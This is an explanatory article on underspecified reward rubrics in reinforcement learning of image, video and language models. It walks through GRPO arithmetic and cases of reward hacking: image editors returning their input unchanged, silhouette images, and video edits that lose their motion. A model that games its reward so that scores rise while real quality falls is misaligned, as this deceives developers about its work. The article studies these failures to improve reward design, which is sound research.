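# Underspecified reward rubrics and shortcut behaviour in reinforcement learning of generative models

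## How a reward is specified and how it can fall short

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers of generative models, which write text, draw pictures, edit video or synthesise speech, usually train the model first to imitate a large body of examples, then use reinforcement learning to move it toward outputs that people would want. Computers cannot directly measure whether an output is what people want, so developers use a substitute score, called a proxy reward. This score may come from a program that checks an answer, a second model that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer, or a second model that applies a list of criteria. Training raises the proxy reward, but it improves the intended quality only to the extent that the proxy captures it.

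An underspecified reward leaves out something the task requires, so unwanted outputs can score as well as wanted ones. For example, if an image editor is rewarded only for preserving the parts of the picture it wasn't asked to change, it can get full marks by returning the picture untouched. Developers have seen similar failures in video editing, speech, image generation, chat, medical and scientific question answering, and mathematics. The outputs vary (a frozen clip, a monotone voice, the same figure of speech in reply after reply), but much the same training step produces them each time, and it is small enough to work through by hand.

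### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. It samples its outputs, so one prompt can yield many different ones. Each output is called a rollout, and a scoring procedure assigns it a number, called the reward. A common method for updating the policy from rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model. An older method, PPO, trains a separate network to estimate how well the policy will do on a prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts with one another.

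For each prompt the policy produces a group of rollouts, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, and each receives a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for every rollout:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four rollouts score 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, their mean is 0.4, and they differ from it by 0.1, 0.1, 0 and −0.2. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared difference, which here is about 0.122. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. In a language model, every token (a word or fragment of a word) is assigned the advantage of its rollout. The update makes the tokens of the first two rollouts more likely and those of the last less likely, and it does not push the 0.4 rollout either way. A clipping rule limits the step. Once a token's probability has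 moved by more than a set fraction, moving it further in the same direction does not increase the training objective.

The advantages depend only on reward differences within the group, not on how good the rollouts are in absolute terms. Adding 0.3 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are all zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. A difference between rollouts therefore affects the advantages only if it changes their rewards.

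Suppose the prompt asks for a courteous reply to a customer's complaint, but the reward counts only correct facts. The first two rollouts, one courteous and one curt, earn 0.5 each and both get +0.82, so courtesy goes unrewarded. If curt replies leave room for more facts, they will tend to score slightly higher, and over thousands of prompts the policy will become curt even though courtesy was never penalised. A reward that included courtesy would also make no difference in a group where every reply was polite, but it would count against the first rude reply, which a reward for facts alone does not do.

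Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47 have a tenth of the spread of the example above but yield exactly the same advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when answers are scored as correct or incorrect, this division produces larger advantages for prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. With a graded reward, when rollouts are about equally good on everything the designers meant to reward, a trivial bias in the scorer can steer the update as strongly as a large difference in quality would.

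GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the policy already samples. In the tests in *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made a majority vote over many samples more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. The tests used a single 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the pattern may not hold for later models. The result still fits the failure discussed here, in which the outputs that take over are mostly easy ones that the policy could produce from the start. Repeated reinforcement can then narrow the policy to one or a few kinds of output. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it is most obvious in image generators.

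The usual countermeasure is a KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty multiplies this divergence by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the objective. *DeepSeekMath* sets the coefficient to 0.04. The penalty doesn't distinguish harmful departures from useful ones. It preserves courtesy in the complaint example only because the starting model was courteous, and it equally preserves that model's faults. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), implementations often set the coefficient to zero and drop the term.

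### Where the score comes from

The simplest kind of reward is a correctness reward. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This reward is hard to fool on the things it checks, but it checks few things. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward for final answers ignores the steps that led to them, which leaves room for lucky guesses and fabricated reasoning.

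A learned preference model can capture more qualities of an output. People pick the better of two outputs, and a model learns to assign scores that predict their choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/s)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and s sets how noisy the choices are. If the scores differ by s, the person has a 73 per cent chance of preferring the higher-scoring output, and if they differ by 3s, the chance is about 95 per cent. In principle the score can reflect anything the raters noticed, but nobody can list what it does reflect, and it tends to pick up surface features that correlated with approval, such as length and formatting.

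The remaining source is a judge with a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric for a prompt as a set of criteria, each naming something to assess, such as correctness, completeness or safety. A judge, normally a language model, decides which criteria an output meets, and a weighted sum turns the decisions into a reward. Positive weights mark things the output should have and negative weights mark faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a form that always lands between 0 and 1:

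score = (weights of wanted criteria met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) ÷ (sizes of all weights)

With weights of 5 and 3 for two criteria and −2 for a fault, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. An answer that does nothing also avoids the fault, so it scores 0.2.

Written principles had guided model training since at least 2022, in a method called Constitutional AI, but rubrics for individual prompts began to spread as training rewards during 2025. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the company Scale AI, was an influential example. Correctness rewards had worked well in mathematics and coding, but most questions in medicine or open-ended science have no answer key that a program can match. Preference models need large numbers of comparisons and introduce surface biases. The paper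 presents rubrics as a middle option between the two. A correctness reward is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion, "matches the known answer", and a weight of 1.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, working from a reference answer and sorting the criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as judge. Compared with a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10, the best rubric method improved results by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

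The smaller gain is probably more trustworthy. HealthBench is itself a rubric test, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and marked the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31 per cent may come from learning what that judge accepts. A second experiment, with training prompts from HealthBench itself, helps show where the gain comes from. Training on the judge's mark alone led to a score of 23.9 per cent. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7, about the same as the 32.0 from rubrics that a model wrote without a reference. Rubrics helped most when they were written from a reference answer (35.9) or by human experts (34.8).

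Rubric-based rewards spread quickly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes their expansion into tasks with no checkable answer and back into mathematics, where rubrics can penalise bad reasoning that a correctness reward would accept. Shan and Shao list versions for software agents, vision and audio.

Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the pitfall criteria did not change the HealthBench score, which stayed at 37.2 per cent. They suggest that good pitfall criteria are hard to write because the writer must guess the model's most common or most serious failures in advance. The writer finishes the rubric before training starts, but a shortcut may appear only after hundreds of updates.

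### Three faults that look alike

When a rubric reward goes wrong, the developer sees the score rise while the outputs get worse. At least three different faults can cause this, and a real rubric shows how they differ. One of the medical prompts in Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric's seven criteria cover the formula, the safe dose, the reason for a partial correction, the worked steps, the patient's data, what the base deficit indicates, and the pitfall of failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

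The rubric may omit something. None of the seven criteria covers false statements about other topics, so even a perfectly accurate judge would give full marks to an answer that meets them all but invents a drug interaction.

Even when a rubric specifies the right criteria, the judge may misapply them. For example, an answer might recommend the full 780 mEq "with caution", and the judge might credit the safe-dose criterion because the answer discusses dose and safety. Mahmoud and colleagues call this verifier failure, and they found it often enough to matter in medical and science training.

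The terms may also combine so that credit for one offsets failure on another. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned for their explicit weighted sum (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls), the weights of the seven criteria add up to 5.3. An answer that explains everything well but names the wrong dose loses 1.0 and keeps 4.3, a score of 0.81. It does well even though the rubric contains the decisive requirement and the judge correctly marks it as failed. The small example with weights 5, 3 and −2 has the same weakness. An answer that meets both wanted criteria and commits the fault scores 0.8, while the cleaner answer scores 0.7. The remedy is gating, a rule that an answer failing one requirement gets no credit for the others.

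Telling the faults apart requires extra scoring. Mahmoud and colleagues give the same outputs and rubric to stronger judges, and if the score drops, the training judge was at fault. If strong judges with the rubric favour outputs that strong judges without it rate worse, the rubric's design may be at fault. Reading the marks criterion by criterion then shows whether the failed requirement was missing from the rubric or was included but outweighed by other criteria. The distinction matters because repairing one fault does not repair the others, and even a better judge cannot credit or penalise a criterion that the rubric omits.

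### Shortcuts, default outputs and reward hacking

A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the intended task. Some shortcuts vary with the prompt, such as guessing a plausible number for each mathematics problem. Others are default outputs, where the policy gives the same low-effort output or style whatever the prompt asks for. The result is called reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the intended quality falls or stays the same.

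In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy and a true reward as hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. That is, there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average total reward under each of the two reward functions. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. If the proxy omits the bedroom and kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms. A proxy that includes every room can also fail. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the proxy counts each as 1. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 and cleaning the kitchen scores 1, although the owner values the kitchen (3) more than the other two rooms together (2.5).

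In the same example, if the rooms matter equally and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, meaning that the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. The kitchen may still stay dirty, because the proxy gives the same score to a robot that skips it as to one that cleans it. Underspecification is therefore broader than hackability, since it also includes ties, like the courteous and curt replies that both received an advantage of +0.82.

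The formal definition is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Practically every usable reward fails that test. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a narrower definition of reward hacking. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and it counts as hacking only cases where optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. This excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also excludes a model whose score doubles while its outputs get no better, which the looser everyday sense of the term includes.

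These ideas come from outside rubric training. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) wrote mainly about classifiers, such as one that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow is on a beach. They already treated reward hacking as the same problem, and cited a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. The formal definition of reward hacking followed in 2022. That year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and trained a policy against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

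In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Its effect resembled stopping early, though they warned that this could depend on their training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that staying close to the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward if the proxy correlates well enough with it. However, they recommend measuring closeness by the χ² divergence between the situations that the two policies reach, instead of the KL divergence.

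How far a policy can safely move depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL distance. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent. Even this slow growth assumes that the comparisons reflect everything the gold reward values. In their experiments the comparisons came from the gold reward itself, so each carried a little information about all of it. A rubric that omits a criterion provides no information about that criterion, however many rollouts it scores.

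## Image editing: returning the input picture unchanged

An instruction-based image editor takes a picture and a written request, such as "remove the sign", and produces a new picture. It should make the requested change and leave everything else alone, but editors often change too much. In examples from *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), adding glasses also alters a person's hair and skin, and recolouring a car also redraws the background. A reward for editing therefore needs a term for preservation, which an untouched copy of the input satisfies perfectly.

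Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, trained an editor that ended up producing such copies. Their project, FIRM, built judges and reward formulas for image models. The editing judge gave each output two marks from 1 to 5. Execution measured how fully the picture carried out the request, and consistency measured how well it preserved whatever the request did not mention. Zhao and colleagues rescaled both marks to run from 0 to 1 and started with a plain average:

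reward = 0.5 × consistency + 0.5 × execution

The policy was Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, an open-weight image editor. Trained with this reward, it began returning pictures nearly identical to its inputs, which scored high on consistency.

### Why copying won

Consistency was easier to raise than execution because one output, the unchanged input picture, raises it for every prompt. The judge's instructions define consistency only by whether anything changed that the request did not mention, so an untouched picture deserves full marks for it whatever the request was. The success of the edit counts only towards execution, and no single output raises that score for every prompt. Adding a hat and turning day into night take different skills, and progress on one may do little for the other.

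Comparing rollouts within a group probably strengthened the effect. Zhao and colleagues sampled 16 edits per prompt and trained with DiffusionNFT, a method that contrasts better and worse samples. *MT-EditFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as normalising rewards within the group, as GRPO does. If all 16 rollouts fail to make the edit, their execution marks are equal and only consistency separates them, so the update favours whichever picture changed least. The update also favours the smallest change when all 16 succeed, but this is useful because it removes side effects.

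A copy can also score higher than a real attempt. For example, a difficult request might produce an edit with execution 0.3 and consistency 0.5, while a plain copy has execution 0 and consistency 1. These scores are invented, but the formulas are the ones Zhao and colleagues tried.

| Reward formula | Hard edit | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 × execution + 0.4 × consistency | 0.38 | 0.40 |
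| execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency) | 0.24 | 0 |

If a weighted sum puts weight w on execution, an edit beats a copy only when

w × execution > (1 − w) × (1 − consistency)

The left side is the credit the edit earns, and the right side is the credit it loses through side effects. In this example, any w above 0.625 would favour the edit. But raising w also reduces the penalty for side effects on every prompt, including easy ones where the policy could have avoided them. *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) points out that the right balance between making the change and preserving the source differs from one type of edit to another. A single weight will therefore be wrong for some types.

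Zhao and colleagues tried a weight of 0.6 on execution and gave two accounts of the result. In the main text, they report that the change slightly reduced the copying but did not prevent it. In an appendix, they report that execution partly improved and that the policy then neglected consistency. Both accounts may be true if the policy copied the input on hard requests and edited carelessly on easy ones.

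### Making execution a condition

The repair was to multiply the terms. Zhao and colleagues call the formula Consistency-Modulated Execution:

reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

This is a soft form of gating. If execution is 0, the reward is 0 however well the output preserves the input, while if execution is 1, the reward ranges from 0.6 to 1 depending on consistency. In a group where every edit fails completely, all the rewards are now 0, so training no longer favours outputs that change the input less.

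The formulas were compared on GEdit-Bench, which is scored out of 10, and ImgEdit, which is scored out of 5. GEdit-Bench has separate scores for semantics and picture quality. The semantic score covers both whether the requested change was made and whether the rest of the image was preserved.

| Reward during training | Semantic score | Picture quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
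| No reinforcement learning | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 × execution + 0.4 × consistency | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The copying policy has the best picture quality of the four, presumably because it returns the photographs undamaged. Both weighted sums left the editor worse than before training. In the training curves, only the gated reward rises steadily. A policy that always copies earns 0.5 under the equal-weight sum, and once all 16 rollouts for a prompt are copies, they earn the same reward, so there is no difference in reward to steer the policy away from copying.

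The formula mattered far more than the choice of judge. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their judge with general vision-language models that they had not trained for the task, the editor still scored 7.69 and 7.65 on GEdit-Bench, slightly above its starting point. They also list a score of 4.06 for Edit-R1, an earlier method that computes the reward from a general model's probabilities for each possible mark. That figure deserves some caution, because an editor trained by Edit-R1's developers scores 7.76 in the same paper.

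The gate also favours completing the request over preserving the rest of the picture. An output that fully carries out the request but redraws the entire picture scores 1 for execution and 0 for consistency, and earns 0.6. A half-finished edit with no side effects scores 0.5 for execution and 1 for consistency, and earns 0.5. Many users would prefer the half-finished edit, since they could ask for the rest. The benchmark scores show no sign that the policy exploited this ordering, but the run lasted only 150 steps.

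### Silhouettes from short prompts

Zhao and colleagues found a different fault when they trained a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their first reward measured only how well the picture followed the prompt, not how the picture looked. Training went as intended on long, detailed prompts, but on short ones that only named objects, the policy began to draw a black shadow of the object. A silhouette of a dog is recognisably a dog, so it satisfied the reward. Longer prompts would usually mention colours, materials or lighting that a silhouette cannot show.

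In the editing case the reward contained the decisive requirement and allowed another term to outweigh it. Here the requirement was missing, so the repair had to add a term as well as multiply:

reward = instruction following × (0.4 + 0.6 × quality)

Quality-Modulated Alignment lowers the reward from 1 to 0.4 for a silhouette that scores 1 on instruction following and 0 on quality. A picture that scores 0.8 on both gets about 0.70. The silhouette still gets 0.4 because the formula makes instruction following the condition and uses quality only as a multiplier.

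The trained model improved on several tests of prompt following, for example from 0.52 to 0.77 on GenEval, which consists mostly of short prompts. Zhao and colleagues say the new reward reduced the silhouettes, but they compared formulas only for editing, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the quality term.

### Copying under a similarity score

Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *ProductConsistency*, found that a reward with no execution term led to copies of the input picture. They wanted an editor that could place a product, such as a bottle with a printed label, in an advertising scene without garbling the label. To compute one of the rewards they tested, they cut the product out of the input and output pictures and passed both cut-outs through an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The reward was the cosine similarity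 between the two embeddings.

The reward compared only the product, which was meant to leave the editor free to change the background. But it gave no credit for changing the background, and the surest way to obtain an identical product cut-out is to reproduce the whole input, which the policy, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, did. *Edit-GRPO* (2026) also measures preservation only outside the region to be edited, but adds a separate reward for following the instruction. Excluding that region avoids penalising the requested change, and the added term rewards the policy for making it.

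Khanna and colleagues scored the results with automatic measures and with GPT-5.1 as a judge. The text error in the table is the sum of the character errors over the words on the product, so it can exceed 1.

| Reward during training | Text error (lower is better) | Product similarity (DINO) | GPT-5.1: aesthetics and instruction following | GPT-5.1: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.068 | 0.708 | 8.25 | 8.10 |
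| Embedding similarity | 0.207 | 0.880 | 5.39 | 7.90 |
| EditReward, a general reward model for edits | 0.277 | 0.781 | 8.31 | 8.68 |
| Cyclic consistency | 0.208 | 0.799 | 8.34 | 8.71 |

The copying policy had the best automatic scores. This is unsurprising because the product-similarity measure, like the reward, compares embeddings of the cut-out product and so does not penalise copying. GPT-5.1 also gave the copies the highest marks for product consistency and text fidelity. Only the mark for aesthetics and instruction following revealed the failure, and it barely showed in the overall score, an average that was just 0.2 below the original model's.

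Their preferred reward, cyclic consistency, compares written descriptions of the product. The product pictures were synthetic, and an image generator had made each one from a description. During training, a vision-language model captions the product in the edited picture, and the reward is the similarity between the embeddings of that caption and the original description. A second reward, with equal weight, compares the words readable on the product with the correct ones. For Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, ordinary fine-tuning first cut the text error from 1.07 to 0.78, and training with these rewards then cut it to 0.21. For FLUX.1 Kontext, which had garbled far less text to begin with, the error fell from 0.129 to 0.120.

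Khanna and colleagues call cyclic consistency a more robust signal, but neither of its parts requires the edit, so a perfect copy should do well on both. The policy probably avoided collapse because captions are coarse. A bottle on a spa shelf and the same bottle on a white background can produce almost the same product description, so a good edit scores about the same as a copy. The image embedding registers small differences in lighting and angle, so it still rewards closeness to the input. If that explanation is right, cyclic consistency removed the incentive to copy without adding an incentive to edit, and the policy's tendency to edit came from earlier training. Cyclic consistency also leads EditReward by only 0.03 points overall, and EditReward did slightly better on text fidelity.

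### Judging what should stay the same

All these formulas depend on scores from a model, and consistency is harder to score accurately than prompt following. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared various models' judgements of pairs of edited pictures with expert rankings. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 77.7 per cent of pairs for prompt following and 66.9 per cent for consistency, while Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 70.3 and 56.0 per cent. Judging consistency requires comparing two pictures closely, and the models often missed fine differences.

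Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their own judge, EditScore, whose reward is the geometric mean of a semantic score and a picture-quality score. This mean is zero if either score is zero, so an unchanged copy with excellent picture quality gets no reward if the judge gives it a semantic score of zero. Using the 7-billion-parameter version and averaging its scores over four readings of each picture, they raised the editor OmniGen2 from 6.28 to 6.68 on GEdit-Bench. With a general model ten times larger as the judge, OmniGen2 reached only 6.42.

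Luo and colleagues trained one version of the judge on labels from GPT-4.1 and another on labels from GPT-5. The two versions were equally accurate, at about 64 per cent, but the GPT-4.1 version spread its scores more widely and led to a slightly better policy (6.38 against 6.29). They conclude that the variance of the reward can matter more than the accuracy of the annotator. The gap is small and comes from a single comparison. One possible explanation is that when a judge's scores are close together, the differences between them are mostly noise, which group normalisation then magnifies.

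Zhao and colleagues based FIRM's judge on the observation that vision-language models describe the differences between two pictures better than they grade an edit. In their labelling process, a model therefore first lists the obvious differences between input and output, then the detailed ones, such as quantity, shape, texture and position. A second step uses this list, both pictures and the request to assign the marks. The consistency scale measures unintended changes. An edit scores 5 if only the requested change is present, and 4 if there is also one significant unintended change, one or two minor ones, or both.

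They produced about 370,000 scores this way and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, FIRM-Edit-8B, to predict them. Because failed edits were scarce in their source data, they rewrote some requests so that the edits no longer matched them. The difference reports helped produce the training labels, but the finished judge receives only the pictures and the request.

On FIRM-Bench, a test set with human marks, FIRM-Edit-8B was off by an average of 0.53 marks for execution, 0.73 for consistency and 0.62 overall. The model it started from was off by 0.66 for execution and 1.12 for consistency, so training helped more with consistency. Gemini 3 Pro's consistency error was still lower, at 0.57.

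Chen and colleagues go further by having the judge list flaws instead of giving marks. The judge writes one list of requested changes that are missing and another of changes that nobody requested. A language model merges the lists from all the rollouts for a prompt into a shared checklist, and the judge checks every rollout against it. Without the merging step, the same flaw might count once for one picture and three times for another. The method normalises the two counts separately within the group and then adds them, whereas FIRM multiplies. It raised FLUX.1 Kontext's average score on four benchmarks, as judged by EditScore, from 5.21 to 5.88. Training the same editor on EditScore's own marks for prompt following and consistency lowered the average to 3.78, so optimising a judge's separate marks evidently does not guarantee a better total from the same judge.

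Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreserveReward*, identify two remaining difficulties. A judge may overlook small local changes, such as those in an animal's markings or a fabric's texture. It may also notice a change but misjudge whether the request required it, which can depend on the whole scene. They trained a judge that works from the full pictures, and guided it with two copies of the model that had extra evidence. One copy sees matching close-up crops, and the other sees both the crops and the full pictures. Both evaluate the judge's written reasoning, and each training step moves the judge toward whichever copy would reduce its scoring error more.

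On the consistency pairs from Luo and colleagues' benchmark, their 27-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 53.7 per cent for FIRM's judge. FIRM's figure may be low partly because Li and colleagues count a tie as an error whenever people preferred one of the pictures, and a judge with five possible marks ties more often than one with 26.

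They also used their judge's preservation scores to train an editor, Qwen-Image-2.1. Its preservation score rose from 8.83 to 9.02 out of 10 on GEditBench v2, and from 3.67 to 4.07 out of 5 on KRIS-Bench. When they used FIRM's judge as the reward model instead, both scores fell below their starting values. But these scores measure only preservation, so an unchanged copy of the input would get full marks. The editor is evidently not copying every picture, because its scores would then be close to the maximum, and the paper's example pictures show completed edits. It may still make smaller changes than it did before training, and these scores can't rule that out.

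### When the execution judge is wrong

Gating makes the reward more sensitive to errors in the execution mark. In the equal-weight sum, any error in that mark is halved. In FIRM's gated formula, the error is multiplied by 0.6 + 0.4 × consistency, which is 0.8 for the hard edit in the earlier example and 1 for a perfect copy. Undeserved execution credit therefore raises a copy's reward the most. If the judge gives the copy a 2 for execution when it deserves a 1, its rescaled execution and its reward both rise from 0 to 0.25, which is more than the 0.24 that the honest attempt earned.

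This error is most plausible when the requested change is small. A judge that cannot detect that the sky is slightly darker cannot distinguish a faithful edit from an unchanged copy. Zhao and colleagues report that general models often overlooked minor changes and gave inflated scores as a result. Their own judge is better on average, and the gate relies on it to recognise failed edits, but FIRM-Bench provides little evidence about this error because it contains few such edits. Only 31 of its 301 execution examples have a human mark of 1 or 2, and only 10 have a 1, although the paper describes the distribution of marks as uniform.

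The opposite error also harms training. If a good edit wrongly receives the lowest execution mark, its reward is zero and the update makes it less likely, whereas a weighted sum would still have given it credit for consistency. If the judge gives every rollout for a prompt the lowest mark, the prompt provides no training signal, which wastes computation but does not push the policy in a bad direction.

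Strict conditions can leave training without a useful signal even when the judge is perfect. Huang and colleagues trained editors on chains of requests, where each edit starts from the result of the one before. They first gave credit for following the instructions only if every edit in the chain succeeded, which matches what a user wants. This gave no effective learning signal. If each edit succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains on average G × pᴷ fully successful chains of K edits. With 16 rollouts, three edits and a success rate of 0.3, the average is 0.43, so most groups would contain no success to learn from. Averaging the marks over the chain restored the signal by giving partial credit. FIRM's formula avoids the same problem within a single edit because its execution mark is graded, so a partly successful edit still earns more than a copy.

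## Video editing: removing the motion

A video editing model changes a clip to follow a written instruction. Flicker is a common fault in the output, so developers often measure temporal consistency, meaning how closely neighbouring frames resemble each other. But neighbouring frames also become more alike when the clip has less motion. If the instruction is to change a walking woman's coat, a clip in which she stands still in the new coat can score higher than one in which she keeps walking.

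In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) call this failure motion collapse, in which optimisation raises the reward while the motion in the edited clips declines. Unlike an image editor that copies its input, the policy may make the requested change in full, but it loses motion that the instruction never mentioned because the user took it for granted.

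### Slowed and frozen versions of the same clip

To test whether a reward detects lost motion, Li and colleagues made three altered versions of each finished edit. Hold-2 keeps every second frame and shows it twice, hold-4 keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and the frozen version shows the first frame throughout. All three are as long as the original edit and contain only its frames. The reward scores all four clips, and the capture rate is the share of cases in which an altered version scores highest. Because three of the four clips are altered, random scores would give a capture rate of 75 per cent.

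The main test used 120 edits from eight editing models, taken from VE-Bench, a collection with human quality ratings. The table gives mean scores for two temporal measures and two learned video rewards, VideoScore and VideoReward. VideoReward also has separate outputs, called heads, for different qualities.

| Measure | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
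| DINO temporal consistency (higher is better) | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
| RAFT warping error (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 | 100% |
| VideoScore | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| VideoReward, text alignment | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |

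DINO is an image encoder, and a consistency measure of this kind typically averages the similarity between the embeddings of neighbouring frames. In a hold-2 clip, half of the neighbouring pairs are the same frame shown twice, with a similarity of 1. For the overall average to be 0.919, the other pairs must average about 0.84. This is lower than the original's 0.869 because those frames are further apart in time, but the duplicates raise the overall average above the original's. In a frozen clip every pair is a duplicate, so the score reaches the maximum of 1. Repeated frames also improve warping error. A program estimates how the pixels moved between neighbouring frames, shifts one frame accordingly and measures the remaining mismatch, which is almost zero when the frames are identical.

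Li and colleagues built a composite reward from measures of instruction following, source preservation and temporal consistency. It ranked an altered version first in 97 per cent of cases overall, and in at least 93 per cent for each of the eight editors. Because they assembled the reward themselves, these are not results for a particular deployed system. Sources differ on how closely it resembles rewards used in practice. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) says the reward for the video editor VIVA covers editing accuracy and temporal consistency, whereas Li and colleagues say it combines CLIP and PickScore, which score how well images suit a text.

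Removing the faulty temporal term lowered the capture rate only to 62 per cent. On a second set of edits, from the model UniVideo, the rate fell from 100 to 83 per cent. The removal ended the preference for stillness, but the remaining terms do not reward motion. They measure appearance, which hardly changes when frames repeat, so the four clips score almost the same and small accidental differences decide their order.

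The learned rewards come close to the 75 per cent expected from random choice, which suggests that overall they are largely insensitive to motion. VideoReward's two heads, however, have opposite preferences. The motion-quality head strongly favours frozen clips, while the text-alignment head usually favours the original, presumably because a still clip cannot show the action described in the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a general vision-language model, did score fully frozen clips lower on the UniVideo edits, giving them an average of 3.71 out of 7, compared with 5.29 for the originals and 5.38 for the hold-2 versions. An image reward applied frame by frame, such as EditScore, does not take the order of the frames into account.

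Li and colleagues asked 25 human raters which of two clips better carried out the instruction, and collected 500 votes. The raters preferred the original to hold-2 in 96 per cent of votes, to hold-4 in 98 per cent, and to a clip with motion borrowed from an unrelated video in every vote. Over these comparisons, the composite matched the majority vote 32 per cent of the time, and VideoReward's motion-quality head matched it 23 per cent of the time.

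The study did not include frozen clips, and its hold versions stutter more than they slow down. A person who crosses the room in the original takes the same time to cross it in the hold-2 clip, but appears in half as many distinct positions. The votes are therefore clear evidence that people dislike the stutter these rewards favour, but less direct evidence about smooth clips in which people and objects move less.

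### From a biased score to a still video

A reward can score frozen clips higher without causing a model to produce them. Li and colleagues made the altered versions by hand, but an optimiser would have to find something similar on its own. They tried three ways of optimising against the composite reward.

The mildest method, best-of-N selection, samples several edits and keeps the one with the highest score. It produced no comparable loss of motion. The natural outputs did not resemble the deliberately frozen clips, so the bias had little effect on which edit was kept.

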